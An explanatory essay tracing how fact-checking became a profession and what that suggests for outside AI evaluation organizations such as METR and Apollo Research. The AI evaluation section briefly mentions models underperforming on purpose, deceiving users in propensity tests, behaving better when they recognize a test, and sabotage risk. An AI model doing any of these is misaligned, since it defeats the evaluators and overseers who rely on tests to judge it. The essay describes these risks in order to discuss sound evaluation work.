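# How fact-checking became a profession, and what that suggests for AI evaluation organizations

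## What do fact-checkers and AI evaluators do, and when does such work become a profession?

Fact-checking, in its newer sense, means investigating someone else's public claim and publishing a reasoned verdict on whether it is true. A fact-checking organization is a group that does this regularly. The practice took its present form in the United States in the early 2000s and has since spread to scores of countries. AI evaluation is younger. AI evaluators are organizations outside the companies that build AI models. They test those models or examine the companies' safety practices, and report what they find.

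For about twenty years, fact-checkers have judged powerful people without any official power to do so. They wrote a code, set up a certifying body, took on Facebook's owner, Meta, as a very large paying customer, and then lost part of that money amid accusations of political bias. AI evaluators now face similar questions about who pays them and whether they are impartial, so they may be able to learn from fact-checking's history.

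### Two jobs with one name

For most of the twentieth century, fact-checkers worked on their own magazine's articles. Graves and Amazeen (2019), in *Fact-Checking as Idea and Practice in Journalism*, date the first dedicated departments to the 1920s, at *Time* and *The New Yorker*. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, *The New Yorker* began checking in earnest after it ran an error-ridden profile of the poet Edna St. Vincent Millay in 1927. The magazine still has a checking department, and Helfand (2025), in *Vaunted*, an article about it, admits to submitting that article with seventy-nine errors. A checker fixed them, in a process that takes perhaps a dozen hours on the phone. Readers would normally never hear of such errors. Writer and checker have the same employer, and both want mistakes fixed before printing.

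A fact-checking organization takes a statement that is already public and announces whether it holds up, which means contradicting a named person in front of an audience. Lucas Graves, a journalism scholar who spent years observing American fact-checkers, told Poynter (2016) that this confrontation is why people constantly accuse them of partisanship. Some organizations mainly do debunking, the checking of viral rumors and hoaxes, while others concentrate on politicians, but both kinds have to persuade outsiders. In an interview with Holan (2016), in *Inside fact-checking*, Graves argued that other journalists are the most important audience, because a politician is more likely to drop a claim once reporters broadly agree that it is false.

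### From a senator's post to a verdict

On June 5, 2026, Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote on X that electricity bills for people living near large data centers had risen by as much as 267% in five years. A week later PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization owned by the nonprofit Poynter Institute, rated the claim Mostly False. *How much have data centers increased electricity prices?* (McCullough, 2026), the article explaining the rating, shows most of the steps in a fact-check.

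Fact-checkers first choose which statements to check, since no newsroom can check everything. *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013), by PolitiFact's founder, lists five questions for choosing: Does the statement rest on a verifiable fact? Might it leave a misleading impression? Is it significant? Are others likely to repeat it? Would a typical person wonder whether it is true? Warren's post easily meets these criteria, since it contained a number that Warren and other senators had already used in a letter to technology companies. Editors using these questions pick what seems newsworthy, so the statements they rate are not a random sample of what a politician says.

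The next step is to examine the speaker's evidence, since PolitiFact puts the burden of proof on whoever makes a claim. Warren's office cited reports from CBS News and *Fortune*, plus local stories about winter bills that had doubled or tripled. McCullough traced the 267% figure to its original source, an analysis that Bloomberg published in September 2025. There, the figure described wholesale prices, which utilities pay to power producers, at certain points on the grid between April 2020 and April 2025. CBS and *Fortune* had made the same mistake as the senator.

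Kenneth Gillingham, an economist at Yale, told McCullough that wholesale prices affect only the supply part of a bill, which is about 30% to 50% of the total. If supply costs made up half of a household's bill at the start and the utility passed on the entire wholesale increase, the bill would rise by about 134%, half the figure in the post. According to federal data, average residential prices actually rose 42% nationally over five years and 94% in Washington, D.C., one of the steepest increases. McCullough also reported evidence supporting Warren. The independent monitor of PJM, a grid operator that covers all or parts of thirteen states, attributed $9.3 billion of one year's capacity costs (payments to power plants for being available) to current and expected data center demand.

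PolitiFact has six ratings, from True down to Pants on Fire. Mostly False means that a statement contains an element of truth but ignores critical facts. Under the procedure Adair described, the writer recommends a rating and a panel of at least three editors decides. The published article ends with a list of sources, including the dates of emails, so that readers can retrace the work.

It would be hard to dispute that the 267% refers to wholesale prices, but easier to dispute the rating. A reader could argue that Warren's post belongs one step up, at Half True, which covers statements that are partially accurate but leave out important details or take things out of context. Graves and Amazeen note that researchers who tested whether different fact-checkers reach the same verdict on the same claim came to very different conclusions.

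### What an AI evaluator does

An AI evaluator may be judging a model, a company's practices, or a company's statements about either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyzes the properties of AI systems and the organizations running them. It defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, which makes verification the activity closest to fact-checking. It defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party, meant to assure others that a company's claims are accurate or that it meets a standard.

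Most AI evaluation so far has measured what models can do. Evaluators give a model tasks with checkable outcomes, such as repairing a faulty program, and record which ones it completes. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, has done this for AI agents, which carry out actions on a computer as well as answer questions. Its tests range from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research. Success shows that the model has the ability. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with a better setup or might have underperformed on purpose.

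A model may be able to do something but rarely do it, so evaluators also test propensity, meaning how a model tends to behave when it has a choice. A tester might build a situation in which a model could reach its goal by deceiving its user, run it many times, and count how often the model does so. However, the model may recognize the test and behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among the weaknesses of testing a finished model shortly before release.

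Reviewing a company's safety claims is the rarest of these jobs and the most similar to PolitiFact's check of Warren's number. The company writes a document arguing that the risk from its model is acceptable, and an outsider examines whether the evidence supports the argument. METR did this for a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on the risk of sabotage by its AI. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first to reach even the lowest of their four levels of audit. Three METR employees are among the paper's many authors, so the assessment is not wholly an outsider's. The paper is still critical of the field as it stood at the end of 2025. It reports that most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access and that systems were assessed once, though companies kept changing them. There is disagreement about whether evaluators should instead work inside the companies.

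AI evaluation organizations fall roughly into nonprofits, commercial firms and government institutes. METR is a nonprofit funded mainly by donations. Apollo Research is a commercial firm that markets a product, Watcher, alongside its research. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body. It and its American counterpart have tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. The categories are linked, since METR names the British institute among its funders.

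### Jurisdiction, boundary work and certification

The sociologist Andrew Abbott argued in *The System of Professions* (1988) that occupations compete for control over kinds of work. The everyday definition of a profession, skilled work that people train for and get paid to do, leaves out this competition. Abbott calls the control that an occupation wins its jurisdiction. Doctors have jurisdiction over prescribing drugs partly because of what they know, but also because the law, the public and hospitals accept their claim to it. In this sense, an occupation becomes a profession to the extent that its members decide who may do the work and what counts as doing it properly, and outsiders accept those decisions.

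Part of winning a jurisdiction is boundary work, the effort to separate legitimate practitioners from pretenders. Graves told Poynter that mainstream American fact-checkers would not accept Media Matters, a group that checks claims on Fox News, as long as it examined only the right and had ties to the Democratic Party, however carefully it laid out its steps. For them, good technique did not make up for a lack of independence. At two international gatherings, however, Graves found professional journalists willing to share what he calls "jurisdictional authority" with people who were not journalists.

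A certifying body formalizes a profession's boundary by examining practitioners against a standard and vouching for those who pass. Certification is weaker than licensing because people can practice without it. The law forbids unlicensed surgery, but anyone may publish a fact-check. A certificate's value therefore depends largely on who asks to see it. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which belongs to the Poynter Institute, has certified fact-checkers since the 2010s. For auditors of AI companies, Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation program with several tiers, and above it an "auditor of auditors" whose standards a government would approve.

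Fact-checking looks like a partial profession by Abbott's measure, since it has a shared standard and a certifier but no exclusive claim to the work. AI evaluation is at an earlier stage, but it might become more fully a profession than fact-checking has. According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. A law that requires an audit must define who counts as an auditor, and those who meet the definition have jurisdiction in the strong sense, an exclusive claim to the work.

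### Capture

Capture occurs when a body meant to judge an actor comes to serve that actor's interests. It can happen without bribery, through money, access, staff or shared outlook, and a safeguard against one of these may not protect against the others.

Dependence on a funder is a familiar way for an organization to lose its independence. A customer who provides most of an organization's revenue can ruin it by leaving, and the staff know this without being told. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, where auditors failed to stop enormous frauds, as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Organizations in both fields have rules about whose money they accept. According to *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*, PolitiFact refuses donations from parties, candidates and elected officials. METR takes no funding from AI companies and turns down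 donations from employees of the leading ones.

Reporters need access to politicians, and one who embarrasses a senator may not get the next interview. Graves and Amazeen describe American fact-checking as partly a response to complaints about "stenographic" reporters who had grown too close to politicians. Fact-checkers mostly avoid this problem. McCullough could have settled the 267% question from Bloomberg's article and federal data even if Warren's office had never replied. Someone who wants to test an unreleased AI model, however, needs the developer's permission. A ban on company money doesn't remove that dependence. The companies whose models METR studies still give it large amounts of free tokens, the units in which they meter the use of their models.

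Career moves can also create conflicts of interest. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to judge it leniently, and one who has just left a developer may be grading former colleagues. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. PolitiFact similarly bars its journalists from working on campaigns or making political contributions.

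Capture through a shared outlook is the hardest kind to detect because nothing changes hands. People with the same training and the same friends may find the same arguments convincing. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophe. Such ties would amount to capture by an AI company only if the company had the same outlook and got easier treatment because of it; otherwise the complaint is one of bias. The same goes for the charge that fact-checkers favor one political party. Both kinds of complaint damage trust, but publishing a list of donors answers neither, since it reveals little about what the staff believe.

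### A rule for using the analogy

Fact-checkers and AI evaluators both judge powerful actors, and both fields began without legal authority, so they rely mostly on their credibility. (Government institutes are a partial exception, but developers have mostly let them test models voluntarily.) These similarities make the comparison worth trying, but they are not enough to support a prediction, since credit-rating agencies share them too. Anyone drawing a parallel between the two fields should therefore name the mechanism that is supposed to produce the outcome and give evidence of it in both.

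Fact-checkers lost some of Meta's money, and evaluators that depend on AI companies for funding could lose it too, because a funder can withdraw. This prediction doesn't apply to METR, which takes no money from AI companies. A similar argument could be made about access, since a developer can stop supplying models and free tokens. But fact-checking offers weaker evidence for that argument, because a fact-checker seldom needs a politician's permission to check a public claim.

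## How did fact-checking grow from a few newsrooms into an organized field?

In the early 1980s, the *Washington Post* ran short pieces beside its news stories that corrected misstatements by President Ronald Reagan. One journalist recalled that the paper stopped because too many readers objected, and left it to the Democrats to contradict him. *Deciding What's True*, Graves's 2013 dissertation and later a 2016 book, includes this episode in its history of the fact-checkers who came later. Thirty years later, the *Post* was giving presidents "Pinocchios" for false statements. Readers still objected, but by then fact-checkers had the support of organizations and prizes.

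### From ad watches to permanent organizations

The 1988 presidential race gave reporters a reason to try again. The candidates spent most of their money on television ads, many of them misleading, while reporters kept covering speeches and policy papers. In 1990 David Broder, a *Post* columnist, proposed treating every ad as if the candidate had said it in a speech. He wanted reporters to ask the campaign for its evidence, get the opponent's rebuttal, investigate, and say plainly what was false. More than half of the largest American newspapers ran at least one of these "ad watches" during the 1992 campaign.

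Ad watches made it more acceptable for a political reporter to publish a judgment about accuracy. Even so, Brooks Jackson hesitated when CNN assigned him to the format in 1991, because calling an ad false seemed to him like editorializing. Research by Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a communications scholar, suggested that a badly designed ad watch could reinforce the ad's message. Jackson worked with her on a design that, among other things, showed the ad at an angle instead of letting it fill the screen.

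Bill Adair, who later founded PolitiFact, remembers the 1990s wave of fact-checking as short-lived, because journalists came to fear that calling something false would look like taking sides. In surveys, though, the share of TV news directors whose stations aired ad watches rose from under 10% in the mid-1990s to almost 50% a decade later. Still, an ad watch was a feature that an editor could drop after any election.

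Hobbyists built one of the first permanent sites. In 1995 David and Barbara Mikkelson, who had no background in journalism, started Snopes as a reference page for urban legends discussed in an online forum. Beaudreau's *Historical Shifts and Present Tensions* describes a typical article from 2009, about a chain email warning that restroom hand dryers spread swine flu. Barbara Mikkelson refuted parts of it, such as a supposed government instruction to remove the dryers, reviewed the academic studies, and labeled the claim "undetermined." By 2010 Snopes had more than 300,000 visits a day and was starting to hire staff. Its traffic showed that debunking had a large audience, but journalists and academics took much longer to recognize debunkers than to recognize political fact-checkers.

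Spinsanity was closer to what journalists would accept. Three recent college graduates founded it in 2001 as a nonpartisan site that corrected politicians, pundits and the press. They wrote more than 400 articles, and outlets including the *Philadelphia Inquirer* carried their work. Graves calls it apparently the first dedicated fact-checking site in the United States, which is true only if Snopes's debunking doesn't count as fact-checking. The site depended on its three founders and closed after the 2004 election.

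In 2003, as CNN was losing interest in his segments, Jackson joined Jamieson to set up FactCheck.org at the University of Pennsylvania, with money from the Annenberg Foundation. They planned it as a project for the 2004 election, but it became a year-round operation after Vice President Dick Cheney cited it in a televised debate and its fame grew. Its university backing helped it avoid many of the commercial pressures on newsrooms.

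PolitiFact also grew out of the 2004 race. At the Republican convention, Senator Zell Miller listed military programs that the Democratic candidate, John Kerry, had voted against. Many of those were procedural votes against versions of bills that Kerry ultimately supported. Adair covered the speech as part of the contest between the candidates and later felt guilty about having passed such claims along unchecked. He proposed a fact-checking site to his newspaper, the *St. Petersburg Times*, which launched it in 2007. He wanted it to be a database where voters could look up all of a politician's ratings.

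The *Post* started its Fact Checker column the same year, under the reporter Michael Dobbs. He was surprised that his colleagues hardly debated the idea, which he thought they would have agonized over a few years earlier. The column ended with the 2008 election and came back permanently in 2011 under Glenn Kessler.

In 2009 PolitiFact won a Pulitzer Prize, the highest honor in American journalism, for its coverage of the 2008 campaign. FactCheck.org was also a nominee. The prize settled much of the argument about whether publishing verdicts was proper journalism. Graves told Poynter that it came quite early. In 2010 PolitiFact began licensing its name and method to newspapers in other states for about $30,000 in the first year and $1,000 a month after that. It had ten state partners by January 2012.

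### Authority without a license

Nobody has to accept a fact-checker's verdicts, so fact-checkers had to give people reasons to accept them. One way was to show their sources. PolitiFact's source lists include people whom the reporter interviewed but did not quote, and its rules forbid anonymous sources. FactCheck.org gave new interns a four-page list of trusted websites, almost all of them run by government agencies. Graves told Poynter that fact-checkers have to show their work because fact-checking invites suspicion.

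This openness has limits. PolitiFact considered publishing interview notes too, but reporters objected that sources would stop taking their calls. Links to statistics also do little for readers who distrust the agencies that produced them.

Rating scales made verdicts easy to quote and compile, but they also implied more precision than the method had. Jackson refused to use one at FactCheck.org because, at a university, somebody would ask exactly what scale he had used. Kessler admitted to Graves that the line between two and three Pinocchios was hard to draw. In 2011 PolitiFact renamed its "Barely True" rating "Mostly False" and applied the new label to old articles as well. Graves thinks the editors would probably have rated some of those statements "Half True" if the harsher label had existed when they voted. The relabeling is a problem for anyone who uses the database to compare politicians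 over time.

Fact-checkers also gained standing when other people cited them. National Public Radio and the *Daily Show* cited their work, and candidates quoted FactCheck.org in ads. Fact-checkers worked hard for this attention. PolitiFact's staff, for example, discussed what time of day to tweet an article and wrote headlines with Google in mind. Graves argues that fact-checkers' status as objective journalists depends partly on who quotes and links to them. The three national outlets cited one another freely but generally avoided citing partisan groups, even when a partisan group's analysis of a claim was indistinguishable from theirs.

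Some politicians also changed their behavior. Kessler told a conference that a Republican leader in the Senate had his staff read every relevant Fact Checker column before a major speech on health care. This is an anecdote, and Kessler has an interest in telling it. Fact-checkers freely admit that other politicians ignore them. Citations of fact-checks are also better evidence of influence than of accuracy, because a candidate will quote any verdict that hurts an opponent.

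### How fact-checkers reach and defend a verdict

To see how the work was done, Graves conducted more than 30 interviews, spent about 160 hours observing, and worked unpaid on PolitiFact's staff for two weeks. He acknowledges that his background in journalism made him sympathetic to the people he studied.

One of Graves's assignments was to check a claim by Glenn Beck, then a Fox News host. During the Egyptian uprising of February 2011, Beck told viewers that the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamic political movement, had openly said it wanted to declare war on Israel. Graves traced this to the *Jerusalem Post*, which had reported that a leading member named Muhammad Ghannem wanted Egyptians to prepare for war. The *Post* had relied on an Israeli business newspaper, which had relied on an Iranian network that broadcast in Arabic. Graves translated Ghannem's name into Arabic, searched for it, and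 found the network's own article, which did paraphrase him as saying something similar.

So the rating depended on whether Ghannem spoke for the Brotherhood. Graves wrote to experts at three think tanks. One replied with the names of four academics who studied the movement. All four said that Ghannem did not sit on the Brotherhood's governing council and that Beck had grossly mischaracterized its aims. Brotherhood spokesmen were also giving reassurances about the peace treaty with Israel. Three editors agreed on a rating of False, and the article listed 18 sources. Beck's staff answered that he had quoted a newspaper accurately. They also pointed to violent remarks about Israel by a popular cleric whom a German magazine had identified as an intellectual leader of the Brotherhood.

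No single document could have settled this. Graves discounted Ghannem's words because they conflicted with official statements, and he trusted his reading of those statements because scholars shared it. In *Anatomy of a fact check*, he argues that when institutions are unsettled, fact-checkers judge a claim by whether the evidence fits together, since they cannot simply compare it with reality. That seems reasonable, but it depends heavily on which sources the checker consults. In the Beck case, all four academics came from one person's referral, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four chosen independently.

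PolitiFact's staff jokingly call the panel of editors that decides each rating the "star chamber." Graves watched more than 25 of its sessions, and only a handful were contentious. He was told that the panel keeps the writer's proposed rating about 90% of the time. The hardest session he saw concerned Mitt Romney's claim that more people were out of work in the United States than were working in Canada. Official unemployment figures contradicted the claim, but Romney's staff got a higher number by including people who had settled for part-time jobs. One editor felt that the official figures understated the problem and that a gentler rating would better tell the story of the unemployed. The panel had to reconvene twice and replace an undecided member before it decided on False, and the writer added some sympathetic sentences. The editors all knew the statistics but were arguing about what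 the article should convey.

When someone attacks a published rating, fact-checkers usually point to their procedure and sources. In 2012, Romney's campaign objected when PolitiFact rated its claim about women's job losses Mostly False. PolitiFact published the complaint, interviewed four more economists, and kept the rating. It does occasionally change a rating. In January 2012, it rated a statement by President Obama about job growth Half True because it judged that he was implicitly taking credit for the growth. It raised the rating to Mostly True the next morning after readers and some of its own editors objected. That August, Nieman Lab (2012) reported that PolitiFact was responding to criticism by making its process for choosing ratings more structured.

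Fact-checkers also note that their peers often reach the same conclusion, which is some evidence that they apply their methods consistently. But the three national outlets use much the same data and have similar ideas about what counts as a good source, so they could all make the same mistake. In his interview with Holan, Graves said that fact-checkers tell readers they are free to disagree, but most of them believe their verdicts are right and in many cases don't think people should disagree.

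### From a seminar room to an international network

By 2014 there were fact-checkers in many countries, but most had never met one another. Adair, by then at Duke University, organized a meeting that June at the London School of Economics. About 50 people came, and the agenda fit on two pages. Graves and Lauer (2020), in *From Movement to Institution*, studied this meeting and the next five, a series that became known as Global Fact. They classified every session by theme and format and measured how much of the 145 hours of sessions went to each theme. They also used field notes, since at least one of them attended each year.

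Methods, funding, impact, and groups introducing their projects took up about 70% of the time at the first two meetings, but less than 25% at the last two, in 2018 and 2019. Sessions on professional standards and collective decision-making first appeared in 2016, and collective decision-making took up 31% of the time in 2018 and 22% in 2019. Two researchers classified every session separately, then discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions until they agreed. Many sessions could still have fitted more than one theme, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the overall shift is too large to be explained by this overlap.

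The field went from its first meeting to a permanent body in a little over a year. For the second summit, in July 2015, Adair commissioned one of the two researchers to compare fact-checks from six outlets, and the results raised the question of whether the field needed standards. That researcher therefore had a small part in the change the two later measured. At the end of the summit, the Poynter Institute announced a grant to establish what became the IFCN. Beaudreau puts the grant at $300,000, from the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic funder, and the National Endowment for Democracy. The IFCN ran the 2016 meeting in Buenos Aires, where participants discussed the pros and cons of a single global standard. That September it published a code of principles with 35 signatories.

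The groups that came to call themselves fact-checkers were very different from one another. As of early 2020, nearly half of the world's fact-checking outlets were not part of a newsroom. Many were civil-society projects, and some had emerged from protest movements, such as those in Gezi Park in Turkey and on the Maidan in Ukraine. According to Graves and Lauer, one reason these groups could unite is that at first none of them had to give anything up. Participants disagreed about whether to use ratings and whether a checker must call the person being checked, and the organizers treated these differences as something to learn from. The groups also shared problems, such as how to check a live event, how to respond when a politician attacks, and where to find money.

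Groups that had joined for the company of their peers later had a financial reason to stay. Some IFCN grants were open only to signatories, and so was Facebook's fact-checking program, announced in December 2016.

Some people never accepted the shared identity. A reporter from *Le Monde* complained privately about all the activists at the 2015 meeting and kept a vow not to return. Others may have stayed away from the beginning, and a study of conferences would tend to miss them. There was also friction between debunkers and political fact-checkers. On a panel at the 2020 meeting, which Beaudreau describes, Giovanni Zagni of the Italian organization Pagella Politica argued that the two groups check different claims with different tools for different audiences. Katie Sanders of PolitiFact replied that journalists could do both. Many fact-checkers in the online chat sided with Zagni, but both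 kinds of work are still called fact-checking.

### Growth, a plateau and closures

The Reporters' Lab at Duke, which Adair directs, has counted the world's fact-checking projects since 2014. There were 110 that year and 453 by the end of 2022, according to Ryan (2025), in *2025 census*. In 2023 and 2024 the total barely moved. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, gives the latest figures, which include projects that earlier counts had missed:

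| Date | Active projects |
|---|---|
| End of 2016 | about 180 |
| 2024 (peak) | 464 |
| End of 2025 | 441 |
| June 1, 2026 | 437 |

In 2025 only 10 projects opened and more than 30 closed, the first year in which closures outnumbered openings three to one. The losses were spread fairly evenly across regions, and fact-checkers still work in 116 countries. The number of projects has fallen only about 6% from its peak, but projects can shrink without changing that number, because an organization that lays off half its staff still counts as one project. In an IFCN survey of more than 100 fact-checkers, three-quarters described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis, and more than a third had cut staff in the previous year. Money was short partly because Meta decided in early 2025 to end its fact-checking program in the United States.

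The *Post*'s column was among the losses. Kessler took a buyout in July 2025, and the paper chose not to replace him. Kessler called this a tragedy. The column had begun almost twenty years earlier and was one of the three that established political fact-checking in the United States. Beaudreau had described Kessler as the personification of the Fact Checker, which helps explain why the column was vulnerable when he left. PolitiFact, by contrast, carried on after Adair stepped down as editor in 2013.

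### Which marks of a profession did fact-checking gain?

Fact-checking now has many of the things that sociologists look for in a profession. It has an association, an annual meeting, a published code, and a procedure for certifying organizations that follow it. Mainstream fact-checkers defend the field's boundary against partisan groups. Outsiders, including prize juries, foundations and technology companies, recognize the field. Fact-checkers also receive training, much of it from employers. PolitiFact, for example, put reporters from its state partners through a three-day course and gave them a manual for the Truth-O-Meter, its rating scale.

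Fact-checking has never had an entry exam. The Mikkelsons would have had no obvious reason to take one in 1995, and a journalism exam might have kept out many of the researchers and activists who joined later. The founder of an Indian site told the 2015 meeting that journalists are not necessarily the people most comfortable with facts. The drawback of this openness is that readers can infer little about someone from the title "fact-checker".

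No law reserves fact-checking for certified organizations. In mid-2020 the IFCN's code had 85 verified signatories, while Duke counted 290 active organizations, so most were uncertified. Such a law could be dangerous, because it would let governments decide who may contradict them. About 30% of the organizations in the IFCN's survey reported government pressure or interference, as Ryan notes, and more than 80 projects operate in countries particularly dangerous for journalists.

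The field also cannot bar individuals from practicing. A medical board can stop a doctor from working anywhere in its territory, but the IFCN certifies organizations, so a fact-checker who loses a job at one can join another or start a website.

Finally, no one has to pay for fact-checking, so the *Post* could close its column without breaking any rule. Many companies, by contrast, must hire an auditor, which guarantees accountants some work.

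## How does the fact-checkers' code of principles work?

When the IFCN published its Code of Principles in September 2016, nobody checked whether signatories followed it. Signatories promised to keep five commitments, on nonpartisanship, sources, funding, method and corrections, and to report on their own conduct. TheJournal.ie, an Irish news site that signed, told readers it would publish its first report within a year and another every year after. Facebook then started using the code to choose its partners, and by the end of January 2017 the IFCN was requiring applicants to satisfy an outside assessor.

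### How a pledge became a condition of payment

In November 2016, the IFCN coordinated an open letter from fact-checkers to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, about the need to fight misinformation. The next month, Facebook announced that outside fact-checkers would rate posts on its network. It needed a way to choose them, and the IFCN had introduced its code three months earlier. According to a note in the IFCN's *International Fact-Checking Network fact-checkers' code of principles* (2016), Facebook made signing the code a minimum condition for taking part.

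This spared Facebook from deciding who counted as a fact-checker. It also made a weakness of the code more serious, since a partisan site could have signed it and then written a favorable report on itself. In January 2017, the IFCN introduced outside assessors and an advisory board to decide on applications, as its managers Orsek and Ozsoy (2020) recount in *IFCN's Code of Principles Transparency Report for 2020*. The timing doesn't prove that Facebook asked for this, and fact-checkers had worried about quality since at least 2015. But the IFCN replaced its system after only four months, and Facebook's decision is the most likely reason it moved so quickly.

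Signing the code was still voluntary. But once Facebook was paying its partners, a fact-checker needed certification to earn that money, and one that lost its certification could lose a customer. AEF-1, a list of minimum conditions for calling an AI evaluation independent, might gain force in the same way if a large customer or a regulator required it.

The IFCN has since made the code much more detailed. In 2018, at the request of 42 signatories, it tightened several criteria on transparency and neutrality. It also replaced a collection of Google Docs with an application website, and Poynter (2018) announced that the public could read both the applications and the assessors' recommendations. A larger revision took effect in April 2020, after six months of consultation and a vote by signatories. It nearly tripled the number of criteria, to 31, and barred media under state control.

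### What each commitment requires

To be eligible, an applicant must be a legally registered organization, or a distinct team within one, and no government, party or politician may control its editorial work. State funding is acceptable if an assessor finds that the state has no say in editorial decisions. At least 75% of the applicant's fact-checks should concern matters that affect people's welfare. The applicant must also have published about one fact-check a week for six months, or for twelve months in countries that already have five signatories. In Poynter's report on this last rule, Peter Cunliffe-Jones, who presented the changes, explained that the IFCN needed to know more about applicants and their motivation.

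The rest of the current text, which the IFCN publishes as *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, sets tests under each of the five commitments. For nonpartisanship, a signatory must apply the same standard of evidence to equivalent claims, whoever made them. It may not support a party or candidate, or campaign on policy issues other than transparency and accuracy. It may not "unduly concentrate" on one side, but the code sets no quota for how many claims to check from each. Orsek and Ozsoy explain that parties rarely produce equal numbers of checkable claims, so a quota would create a false balance. Signatories must choose claims mainly for their reach and importance, and publish a short statement about how they choose.

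The sourcing rules are easier to apply. Readers should be able to repeat the work, so a fact-check must identify all significant evidence and link to it where possible. Fact-checkers must use primary sources when suitable ones exist, and check every key element of a claim against more than one named source unless only one is relevant. The primary-source rule matters in cases like Elizabeth Warren's 267% figure, where the news reports her office cited contained the same mistake.

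The code's rules on funding and organization require every applicant to explain who controls editorial decisions and give the professional backgrounds of its key staff. An independent organization must also publish its legal form and list every source that provided 5% or more of its revenue in the previous financial year. A fact-checking team inside a larger media company makes a statement about ownership instead, so a newspaper's team does not have to name the paper's biggest advertiser.

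The commitment on method requires fact-checkers to publish how they select, research and write their articles. Each article must include relevant evidence on both sides. Fact-checkers should try to contact the person who made the claim, but they don't have to wait for a reply, or drop the original claim if the speaker later adds caveats. The code has no rule about rating scales, so it allows both Jackson's refusal to use one at FactCheck.org and PolitiFact's six ratings.

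Finally, a signatory needs a corrections policy that readers can easily find. The policy must cover major mistakes, especially those that change a verdict, and the signatory must try to ensure that people who saw the original also see the correction. The signatory must also tell readers that they can report violations of the code to the IFCN. If a team belongs to a media company, the company must also have an honest corrections policy and follow it.

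### Getting certified and staying certified

The applicant submits links and documents as evidence that it meets each criterion. IFCN staff then find an outside assessor, usually a journalism professor, researcher or media consultant who knows the country. The assessor can ask for changes, many of them small, such as fixing a broken link or adding a missing biography. In 2020, the IFCN was working on having assessors read a random sample of fact-checks, which would make it harder for an applicant to show only its best work.

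After the assessor makes a recommendation, the advisory board votes, and an applicant needs a majority. According to the IFCN's *Advisory Board* page, there are 15 seats for people from signatory organizations and up to four for independent members. Lori Robertson, the director of FactCheck.org, holds one of the signatories' seats. All members are unpaid. The independent members do not vote on applications. One of them is Neil Brown, the president of Poynter, which owns both the IFCN and PolitiFact, so the rule keeps him from voting on his own institute's fact-checkers. But it also means that every voter works for a signatory. These voters know what good fact-checking looks like, but they also have reasons to be kind to colleagues or hard on rivals.

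In 2020, each applicant paid a $200 fee, and the IFCN paid the assessor $350. The IFCN covered the difference, $17,550 over 117 applications, with a grant from Luminate, a philanthropic organization. Assessors had to judge 31 criteria, and $350 is too little to pay for a deep investigation. However, the IFCN picks the assessor, so applicants cannot choose a lenient one.

The IFCN accepted 81 applications that year, 58 of them renewals, and rejected more than 15. Common reasons for rejection included inadequate sources, ties to a political party or the state, and a lack of legal registration, which some governments make impossible to get. The IFCN waived the funding disclosure rule for one applicant because naming its donors could have endangered people. A rejected organization can reapply after three months.

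Demand has grown since then. The IFCN paused new applications for a time and reopened them in January 2024, as the Nigerian fact-checker Dubawa reported. Poynter's article *As threats grow, fact-checkers double down on standards, IFCN report finds* puts the total for 2024 at 226 applications, of which the IFCN certified 116. An application takes about six months and many remain open at the end of a year, so the others weren't necessarily rejected. Signatories must repeat the whole assessment to renew, and those with five successful renewals now do so every two years.

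Anyone can complain that a signatory has violated the code. Between April and December 2020, the IFCN recorded 167 complaints about 11 signatories and judged 14 of them legitimate. One person or group had sent a large share of the complaints, all about a single signatory. Most complaints concerned particular verdicts in Facebook's program, which the IFCN does not rule on. A legitimate complaint goes to the assessor who handles the signatory's next renewal, so it could be a long time before the assessor considers it.

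The IFCN can also bring a renewal forward. In 2020, after people raised concerns about the nonpartisanship of StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checker, the IFCN invited it to reapply before its status expired. StopFake reapplied, and the IFCN approved it. The IFCN opened no official investigation of any signatory that year, although its guidelines include a section on alleged breaches. Failing a renewal is the more routine risk for signatories. A signatory that fails drops off the public list, and the IFCN warns readers that an organization missing from the list is not a signatory, even if its website still has the badge.

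A commenter on Poynter's article objected that complaints are not public, so outsiders cannot tell which ones reach an assessor. The IFCN says that filtering complaints protects fact-checkers from coordinated harassment, and the flood of complaints in 2020 suggests that such harassment is a real problem. But the IFCN could publish the legitimate complaints and what it did about them without helping harassers much.

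### The Weekly Standard and ThinkProgress

In December 2017, Facebook added *The Weekly Standard*, a conservative magazine, to its fact-checking partners, which were then ABC News, the Associated Press, FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and Snopes. Gateway Journalism Review called the magazine the group's first explicitly partisan member and noted that its fact-checking team was only weeks old. Many conservatives distrusted the existing partners, and adding a conservative one might have persuaded some of them that the program was fair. Angelo Carusone, the president of Media Matters, objected that the magazine had described itself as an opinion magazine. Mainstream fact-checkers had excluded Media Matters itself from their field for being partisan.

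The dispute became more concrete in September 2018, when ThinkProgress, a liberal news site, published an article by Ian Millhiser. Its headline stated that Brett Kavanaugh, then a Supreme Court nominee, had said he would "kill" *Roe v. Wade*, the decision that protected abortion rights. Kavanaugh had not used those words, and Millhiser had combined two of his statements. At his confirmation hearing, Kavanaugh endorsed a test from a 1997 case for deciding which unwritten rights the Constitution protects, and in a 2017 speech he had said that *Roe* was inconsistent with that test. *The Weekly Standard* rated the claim false.

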